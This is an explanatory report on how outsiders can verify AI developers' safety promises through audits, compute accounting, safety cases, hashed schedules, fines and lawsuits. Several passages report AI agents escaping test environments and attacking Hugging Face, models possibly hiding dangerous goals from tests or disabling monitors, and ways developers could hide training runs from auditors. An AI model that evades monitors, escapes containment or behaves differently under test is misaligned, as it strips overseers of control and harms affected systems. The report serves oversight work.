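Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and one on whether the models have tried to do so and whether anyone would notice. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that the project had no public start date. Even if the four-month project had begun on the day of the announcement, it would not end until mid-March. METR's report on OpenAI's training run has no public date.

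The reports could reveal failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and Apollo has promised to include the questions it couldn't assess. A report that found no failures would be less informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results mean much outside the settings where evaluators tested the model.

METR's work at Anthropic could be the most direct check on whether a developer keeps its promises, although METR has not announced a date for that either. Anthropic is due to announce in January whether it has met its "eyes on everything" goal, and METR's team may be able to see how much of the company's critical work the central records cover. If METR publishes that share, overseers can compare an outsider's figure with Anthropic's verdict. If Anthropic removes the figure, METR can at least tell overseers about the removal.

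## What can be checked without taking the developer's word?

Overseers have few experts to send into companies, so it helps to sort a developer's promises by what it would take to check them. Anyone with a web browser can find out in a minute whether Anthropic published its December policy proposal on time, but METR may need months inside the company to find out how much of Anthropic's critical work the company's central records cover.

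| What a check requires | Examples | What the check can settle |
|---|---|---|
| A public trace | Publishing a framework by a deadline; keeping a model off the market | Whether and when the developer did it |
| Access to the company | Monitoring all critical work; tightening security; pausing a training run | Whether the developer did it, in the systems and period the auditor examined |
| Waiting until the situation arises | Delaying a model when a rival is about to take the lead | In advance, only whether the developer is able to do it |

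Some promises belong in more than one row. For example, anyone can see that Anthropic has published a Risk Report, but only someone with inside access can tell whether it is accurate. Outsiders can inspect the finished work for only one of the seven Roadmap goals that Anthropic had closed by 19 October. An auditor with inside access could probably have determined whether most of the others were met.

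An auditor can find out who has the authority to stop a training run, hold a drill to see how long stopping takes, and look for contracts that would penalise a delay. A developer that fails these checks probably can't keep a promise of restraint. If it passes, an overseer still has to judge from its incentives and past conduct whether it would keep the promise, because no amount of access will show how its directors would vote on a choice they haven't faced.

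### How deep an audit goes

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model, with its safety filters on and off; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
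| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Also internal safety documents, samples of logs, records of past incidents, and staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, including the inner workings of every model | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
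| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, and sites inspected without warning | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The costs are loose estimates. According to the January 2026 proposal, auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year. It gives early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments begin soon. Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But they openly acknowledge that the lower levels can establish little.

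At AAL-2, auditors depend heavily on samples. Suppose Anthropic says its central records cover all critical development work. An auditor picks 30 pieces of that work at random and looks for each one in the records. If a tenth of the work is missing, she has a 96% chance of finding at least one gap. If a hundredth is missing, her chance is only 26%, and she would need a sample of about 300 to raise it to 95%. She also needs a complete list of the company's work to sample from. If Anthropic supplied the list and left a project off it, she could not find that project by sampling.

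### Accounting for computing power

An auditor can look for work missing from a developer's list through compute accounting, which means tracking how the developer used its computing power and comparing the total with what it reported. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the auditor examines 30 days, or three million chip-days. The company's records assign 2.7 million of these to named jobs and show chips idle or under repair for another 200,000. The remaining 100,000 chip-days would be enough to run 10,000 chips for ten days, so the auditor would ask how the company used them.

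Compute accounting could help check some of OpenAI's promises. While its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in August, the company was still doing "smaller-scale training", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An auditor with records of every job could check whether a run of the planned size had started, and whether several smaller runs added up to one. Similar records could have shown how much computing power OpenAI's 2023 safety team received each month, though someone would still have had to decide what counts as safety work.

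The totals can also balance when the descriptions are false. A developer could record a training run as customer traffic, or rent chips that the auditor doesn't know about. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that AAL-3 auditors have cryptographic records of how the developer used its chips, including proof of the training it did. It acknowledges that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing power on trust.

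### Safety cases

An auditor can judge whether a safeguard is good enough by examining the developer's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to other safety-critical industries. A developer might claim that a model could not sabotage the company's research unnoticed, then divide this into smaller claims, such as "the model cannot disable its monitor", and give evidence for each. The auditor can then look for the weakest claim and ask how much of the argument depends on it.

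On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using such arguments during training, before a model is finished. It argued that structured safety documentation should be required for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

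Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced. An overseer can't tell from this whether OpenAI now writes full safety cases or has given that name to simpler documents. OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI or its foundation, so an overseer who wants an independent opinion would need someone else to read the safety case and its evidence. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, AAL-2 auditors would do that and verify most or all of the claims.

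### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has already tried something similar at Anthropic. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of three of the company's risk assessments. Each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low, but it was less satisfied with some of Anthropic's reasons.

METR could confirm that Anthropic's redactions were honest. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the full text with the public version and found that the cuts were small, clearly marked and justified. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered five more cuts. METR thought the missing passages would not have told the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. Without such a review, an ordinary reader can't tell whether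 a company has removed a trade secret or a bad result.

METR also found an error that outsiders would have missed. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not take over the work of the company's researchers. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to Anthropic, none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools. Five had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

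A bigger flaw in the survey was that the lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought there was a 45% chance gave the same answer as someone who thought there was almost none. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. But METR accepted the report's conclusion because of METR's own tests, and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science after months of public use.

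METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. It published one review of the original report and another that anticipated the corrections, and advised readers to use the review of the original report. This kept the mistake visible. In 2025, by contrast, METR's published review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. An overseer judging how careful a developer is should ask for the earlier version, since it includes problems the developer later fixed.

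METR could not confirm everything. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, and had to judge from them whether anyone had felt pressure to change an answer. In March it said it was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the tests were artificial, in which case good behaviour in them would be weak evidence. It also said it would have been less confident that the overall risk was very low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer would not have that kind of evidence before a release, or for a model that only the developer's staff use.

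METR also left parts of the February Risk Report unreviewed, including the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's next report, in August, disclosed a failure in that area, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, describes an eleven-month gap in the company's filters that it hadn't noticed earlier. A reviewer who only read Anthropic's documents could not have found a fault that Anthropic didn't know about. Someone would have had to send test requests through every route into the models to see whether the filters stopped them.

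In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. He thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report.

The reviews also went out of date quickly. METR began its second 2026 review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, warning that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, and that the finding should lapse when those conditions change.

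Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's 2026 reviews. It vetoed neither and made no substantial cuts, and METR reworded only one minor point in the March review to protect confidential details. But readers could not know whether Anthropic would have allowed a damning review. Anthropic gave up its veto in its October agreement with METR.

### Signatures, staff reports and incident records

For its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to fill out an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. Anthropic completed it, but METR could not publish the answers. A developer could instead have a named officer sign a public statement, such as "On 1 January 2027 our central records covered every project on the attached list." Overseers would then know exactly what the company claimed and who was responsible for the claim.

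An officer can sign a certification in good faith and still be wrong, as could have happened if one had certified Anthropic's filters during the eleven-month gap. Requiring the officer to state what she checked and when would help, because an auditor could then repeat the check.

Employees can tell an auditor about problems that are not in any document, such as a project missing from the official list. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protected channels for such reports and rewards for staff who disclose computing power the company has not accounted for. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. That question is worth asking, but a company may not know about complaints its staff were afraid to make. If employees could write directly to the auditor, she would not have to rely on the company to pass on their reports.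 A lack of reports still wouldn't show that nothing was wrong, especially at a company that had recently dismissed people over their contact with outsiders.

Incident records help show whether safeguards work in practice. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An auditor could compare the logged times with both limits.

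The logs contain only what the monitors detected. The auditor could estimate how much the monitors miss by planting harmless imitations of a breach. If the monitors caught 45 of 50, they would be missing about a tenth of breaches like those, and perhaps more of the kinds she hadn't thought to imitate. Overseers also shouldn't rely on incident counts alone, because a company that improves its monitoring will probably report more incidents.

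### Fingerprinting a secret schedule

An auditor needs to know what the developer originally promised, which is difficult when part of the promise is secret. Anthropic redacts parts of its public Roadmap, and the contents page of its February Risk Report lists an appendix whose title is also redacted. The company could quietly make the full text easier to satisfy before showing it to an auditor.

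A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, would prevent this. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The common method SHA-256 produces 64 characters however long the file is. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint, or to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

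The developer would add a long random string to the end of its finished, unredacted schedule, calculate the file's cryptographic fingerprint (a hash), and publish the fingerprint somewhere it can't edit later, such as a regulator's register. Without the random string, an outsider who could guess everything in the schedule except one number might try different numbers until the fingerprint matched. When the goals fall due, the developer would give the full file to an auditor, who would calculate the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, the auditor has the original wording and can grade the developer against it.

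A developer could still cheat by publishing fingerprints of a hard schedule and an easy one, and later revealing only the easy one. To prevent this, it should register a single numbered fingerprint for each version and keep every old file. It could also fingerprint each goal separately, so it can reveal one without the rest.

A matching fingerprint proves what the developer promised and that the text existed by the date the fingerprint was published, but not that the developer kept the promise. It also does not make a vague promise clearer. An auditor could confirm that the words "strong majority" had not changed and still not know what they meant. But a fingerprint takes almost no effort to produce and gives an attacker no useful information, so a developer would struggle to justify refusing to publish one.

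### Rewriting "a strong majority"

The table shows how Anthropic could reword its July 2027 security goal so that an auditor could mark it met or unmet. The numbers in the new version are invented.

| | Current goal | Version an auditor could mark |
|---|---|---|
| List | Partly public; Anthropic added to it in October | 30 numbered items, fixed by a fingerprint published on 15 January 2027; later additions go on a separate list |
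| Count | "Strong majority" | At least 24 items, including all eight marked essential |
| Date | 1 July 2027 | Working on 1 July 2027; the auditor reports by 1 August |
| Evidence | Not specified | A test for each item, written into the list before the fingerprint is published |
| Grader | Anthropic | A named outside auditor, whom Anthropic can't replace without explaining why in public |

Without the essential items, Anthropic could finish the 24 easiest improvements and leave the most important ones undone.

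Writing the tests would take the most work. An auditor can check that "a researcher's ordinary account cannot copy a model out of the secure network" by logging in with such an account and trying, but "improve access controls" is too vague to mark as met or unmet. The goal also needs a rule for items she can't test, and the safest is to count them as unmet.

Suppose that in July Anthropic announces it has finished 26 of the 30 items. The auditor passes 23, one short of the goal, fails two, and can't test one because the system is offline. Under the current wording, Anthropic could call 26 out of 30 a strong majority, and nobody outside the company could show otherwise. The auditor could publish "23 of 30, including all eight essential items" without revealing to attackers what any of the items are. An overseer would then know that Anthropic had narrowly missed its goal but had done the most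 important work.

A fixed list can become outdated. If Anthropic found a worse weakness in March, it should fix that first, even if it then missed the July count. The auditor could report results separately for the original list and the additions. Overseers could then see that the company had missed its original goal and decide whether it had a good reason.

### Too few auditors, and who pays them

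With a goal like this, an auditor can be fairly sure whether a lock works. Testing an AI model is harder, because nobody has reliable methods for some of the dangers. Anthropic's model did so well on most of its tests of independent work that they could no longer establish an upper limit on its abilities, so Anthropic turned to a staff survey. METR thought better tests were still feasible. It also recommended keeping some methods for the final assessment and never using them to improve the model, so that a good result would be less likely to come from training to the test. Until methods improve, auditors can be more confident that a developer ran the tests it promised than about what the results mean.

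Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them own shares in AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would allow recent employees to do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. It also proposes an accreditation scheme for auditors and partnerships between large professional services firms and organisations that specialise in assessing AI. These steps could enlarge the pool, but training people takes time, and developers compete for the same experts.

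An auditor paid by the company she examines has a reason to be lenient, even if her fee doesn't depend on the result, because she may want to be hired again. Other professions limit this by treating a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are too few leading AI developers for that to work easily. If an auditing firm's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of the firm's fees. The proposal suggests that auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of clients.

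The proposal is stricter for AAL-3, where the money for audits must come from someone other than the audited company. Developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire and assign auditors. The proposal calls for progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026. It also calls for an organisation to inspect the auditors themselves, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

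Paying auditors independently does not guarantee them access. Under the proposal, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused to show them something without good reason, as auditors in other fields already do. An auditor will find that easier if the company can't respond by replacing them the next year.

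## Who can make a broken promise costly, and does that make promises vaguer?

A developer may break a promise even when it expects an auditor to notice, if the consequences are mild enough. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in these terms in 1968, and the same arithmetic applies to promises. A developer that cares only about money will keep its word when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone detects the breach and makes the company pay, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the promise.

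Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model until a safeguard works, but could earn an extra $100 million by releasing it early. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the developer would still profit even if it were certain to be fined. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, which would deter the early release if the chance of having to pay it were above one in six.

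| Chance of having to pay | Largest gain a $1 million fine outweighs | Largest gain a $600 million fine outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $30 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $120 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million |

These are maximum fines, and regulators may settle for much less. California could also allege several violations at once. But even a 20% chance of paying the maximum fine for 50 violations would cost the developer an expected $10 million, a tenth of what it gained.

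A $1 million fine works better for promises that are cheap to keep. If skipping a required risk assessment would save a developer $300,000 in staff time, and the state office expecting it would almost certainly notice, the fine is more than enough to deter the developer. The same law can therefore get developers to file their paperwork but have little effect on whether they hold back a profitable model.

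A developer whose breach is exposed can also lose customers, staff and political goodwill. Suppose those losses come to $50 million. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected cost of a breach is $10.2 million, and the fine accounts for only $0.2 million of it. A law that doubled the chance of exposure, for instance by protecting whistleblowers, would double that expected cost. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents, and those provisions may deter more breaches than its fines do.

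### Which laws reach which promises

| Law | What it reaches | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, false statements about them, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
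| Illinois's SB 315 | Adds audits | Depends on the violation | Audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever the developer has promised | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
| Consumer-protection law | Misleading statements to the public, in any document | $2,500 per violation in California | States have several suits pending against OpenAI |
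| Securities law | Specific false statements to investors | Damages and fines | In force, with exceptions for vague optimism and many forecasts |

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. The law covers catastrophic risks, which Fortune (2026) describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance, but a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

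A dispute over the law began within weeks of it taking effect. In February the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how a company can benefit from unclear wording once a law makes it enforceable.

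The EU's AI Act sets developers' duties directly, so they can't escape those duties by promising less. The code of practice is voluntary, and departing from it is not an offence in itself. Signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets the Act's duties, while companies that don't sign have to show this another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

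Securities law rewards vagueness more directly. American courts often dismiss general optimism as "puffery", too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in the health insurer Cigna, who had pointed to general statements about integrity and compliance in its code of ethics. But in 2012, after an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine, a federal judge let investors sue the company over its statements about safety, which included specific accident rates. An AI developer therefore takes much less legal risk by telling investors "We take safety seriously" than by telling them "our filters cover every route into our models".

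Forecasts have separate statutory protection if the company warns investors about what could go wrong. That protection doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering, so Anthropic had less protection for forecasts in its offering than it has for forecasts it makes now.

The state laws may not last in their present form. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, all of which Bonta opposed. An overseer counting on Illinois's audits in 2028 should allow for the chance that Congress will have overridden them by then.

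### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to turn the business its nonprofit controlled into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Both attorneys general could demand something in return. Attorney General Bonta of California said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

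The most important concession on safety is that when the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release.

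Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, checked 20 commitments in September against what was publicly known.

| Campaign's verdict | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee has the power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Company leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others |
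| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run three board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | OpenAI publishes a yearly report on progress towards its mission |

The evidence that the committee uses its power is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, who said it had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused others by asking for more information. That is better evidence than a clause in an agreement, but outsiders don't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

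"Presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody has seen a breach. The rule about directors' motives is even harder to check, since an outsider would need to know what the directors discussed. Because of the Hugging Face hack, Not For Private Gain doubts that the directors followed this rule, but a board could consider only the mission and still misjudge a risk. The campaign's criticism of the committee's resources is more specific. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

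The attorneys general had the most leverage before they agreed to the restructuring, much as the FDA does before it approves a drug. They kept some powers, including the right to receive 21 days' notice before certain changes and to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement, but reopening it would be much harder than refusing to sign would have been.

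### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit contains two claims, neither directly under SB 53.

The first is that OpenAI misled the public, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, relies on OpenAI's repeated assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. It alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has since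 said that its monitors of the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", which supports part of the allegation.

To win on this claim, the state must show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead people. The exact words OpenAI used will matter a good deal, because an assurance of "constant oversight" would be easier to disprove than one of "appropriate safeguards".

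The second claim is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so a developer that had never published anything about safety could face it too.

California wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted 100,000 misled customers, the penalty would be $500 million.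 California has won large sums this way before, including about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

Making a company give up its profits from a breach is not enough to deter it. A developer that gains $100 million from a breach and has a 20% chance of having to give it up keeps $80 million on average. To make the breach unprofitable on average, the court would have to add a penalty of more than $400 million to the lost profits.

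OpenAI disputes the state's account. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to target one company for a problem all the major AI labs have found. He also said OpenAI had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe (Detrow and Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The complaint describes what OpenAI handed over as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The 80 cases of lost control are OpenAI's own count, and not all of them were cyberattacks.

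The claims in the case are still allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the filing, mentions no action by the court.

Even before a verdict, the suit could give overseers evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, might produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". A settlement before trial could keep much of that private. The investigation has already revealed the figure of 80, which NPR noted was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

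Other plaintiffs are using similar laws. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) requests court orders rather than money. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation on claims that include fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state requested a temporary injunction in September, and that request was still pending when Digital Policy Alert recorded it.

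### Contracts, bonds and insurance

Customers can also write penalties into their contracts. Suppose a group of hospitals buys a model for $10 million and withholds $2 million of it until an agreed tester confirms that a promised safeguard works. The hospitals will almost certainly notice if the test fails or never happens. If the chance that they notice is 90%, a developer that doesn't deliver loses an expected $1.8 million, nine times the expected cost of a $1 million fine that it has a 20% chance of paying.

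Buyers can also ask for liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance, such as $50,000 for each week a safeguard is late. The buyer then doesn't have to prove what it lost, which would be difficult if the safeguard was missing for six weeks and nothing went wrong. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the likely loss, so the hospitals couldn't demand $100 million as a punishment.

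A performance bond works for larger promises. If the company fails to deliver, a third party called the surety pays and then tries to recover the money from the company. US law has long required such bonds from builders on large federal projects. An AI developer could post one for a safety goal with a deadline, and an outside auditor would judge whether the developer met it. If the auditor has an 80% chance of catching a failure, and failing would save the developer $100 million, the bond must exceed $125 million to make failing unprofitable on average.

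Whether a developer offers a bond can also help overseers judge its reliability before the deadline. On a $125 million bond, a developer with a 5% chance of missing its goal would expect to lose $6.25 million, while one with a 60% chance would expect to lose $75 million. If the trust gained by offering a bond is worth $20 million to each developer, only the more reliable one will offer it. A developer might refuse for other reasons, such as the difficulty of predicting research, so a refusal is stronger evidence of unreliability when the goal is a filing system than when it is a new way to detect deception.

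Insurance can weaken a developer's motive to keep its promises, because the insurer pays for part of the harm. An insurer can restore some of that motive by charging less once a safeguard has passed a test, or by refusing to cover losses that occur while the safeguard is switched off. But if the insurer refuses to cover a loss, the people harmed by the developer might have nobody able to pay them.

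Private contracts leave out most of the people a safety failure could hurt. Hospitals will bargain over patient records, but they have little reason to pay more for a promise that protects a foreign government's database. When a few developers sell the best models, only large customers can bargain. Governments are in a better position than most customers because they buy on a large scale and are responsible for people who aren't party to the contract.

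### Do penalties teach developers to promise less?

A developer that tries hard to meet an ambitious goal may still miss it. Suppose the developer values each promise for the goodwill it earns, but a regulator fines it $20 million for every missed promise the regulator can prove. The developer may then prefer a goal it can't miss, or one that nobody can prove it missed.

| Promise | Goodwill | Chance of missing it | Chance the regulator proves a miss | Expected fine | Net value |
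|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious and precise | $5 million | 50% | 80% | $8 million | −$3 million |
| Modest and precise | $2 million | 10% | 80% | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Ambitious but vague | $5 million | 50% | 10% | $1 million | $4 million |

The fine makes an ambitious but vague promise the developer's best option, whereas without it an ambitious and precise promise would do as well as any other. Overseers can reduce this incentive by giving vague promises less credit. If the vague promise earned only $1 million in goodwill, its net value would fall to zero.

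Anthropic avoided the problem in its February 2026 policy by presenting its dated plans as goals it may revise. It argued that its earlier policy had pushed it to build safeguards, and that public goals could keep up the pressure without committing it to things it might be unable to do. Part of Holden Karnofsky's case for this approach is that a company that must stop when its safeguards fall short has a reason to conclude that they are good enough, or that its model isn't dangerous yet. If the company may admit a shortfall and carry on, its reports could be more honest.

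Williams and Freund's assessment for GovAI supports part of that case, since they preferred an honest goal to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep. But they also objected to the company grading itself, and letting it revise its goals does not address that objection. Anthropic's log gives some support to both views, since the company admitted falling short of its goal on Claude's constitution and then retired the goal.

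Critics reply that such goals aren't binding. If a developer can change a target whenever keeping it becomes expensive, the target will fail when an overseer most needs it. Karnofsky's argument is also weaker for a rule that an outsider enforces. A company that judges its own safeguards can talk itself into a convenient answer, but it would have more trouble persuading an auditor who gains nothing from the release.

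Some evidence from outside AI supports the worry about penalties. Jiang and her colleagues found that firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure were more likely to let their climate targets disappear. But fines can't explain all the vagueness in AI developers' promises. The frameworks already contained the loose phrases Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could fine developers.

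### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's decision to write a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for its legal duties is the closest thing to a test of the objection. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent promise |
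| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges dangers and safeguards | The internal Safety Advisory Group | No equivalent assignment |
| Models that only staff use | Covered | Largely left out |

The last difference matters a great deal after July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down". As the objection predicts, the stricter promises remain where breaking them is less likely to lead to a fine. The timing also fits, because OpenAI published the new framework in May 2026, about three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking California law by departing from the old one.

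Another possible explanation is that a company that has to satisfy both California and the EU might reasonably write one document containing only what they require. In December 2025, Anthropic had similarly published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, and it had not faced the same accusation. Not For Private Gain is also an interested source, because one of its authors, Tyler Whitmer, is a lawyer for the nonprofits suing OpenAI and four other developers.

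OpenAI also kept the older document and acted on it in August, when it restricted work on Astra. So the evidence shows that the company made fewer of its promises enforceable, not that it promised less overall. The objection would be stronger if OpenAI now also removed those stricter promises from the Preparedness Framework, or stopped adding new ones to it.

The older framework has a gap that legal risk doesn't explain. In April 2025 OpenAI left the safeguards for critical capabilities to a later update, planned for before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had still not made the update when it classed Astra as critical in September 2026. The campaign concluded that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. A law could have required OpenAI to write the missing section first.

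### Penalising silence and false reports

One reply to the objection is to change what the penalty is for. A developer could revise or miss a goal without being fined, as long as it promptly said so, gave its reasons and kept the old wording public. It would be fined for failing to report the result of a goal, changing a promise without disclosing the change, or claiming a success it had not achieved.

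| What happened | Result under this rule |
|---|---|
| Anthropic moved a deadline for its secure research environment by 138 days and explained why | No fine, and the original date stays on the record |
| xAI let its May 2025 deadline for a revised framework pass without an announcement | A fine that grows until the company reports |
| OpenAI removed its ban on military use in a rewrite it described as clearer | A fine for the undisclosed change |
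| A developer reports that a safeguard works when it knows that it doesn't | The largest fine |

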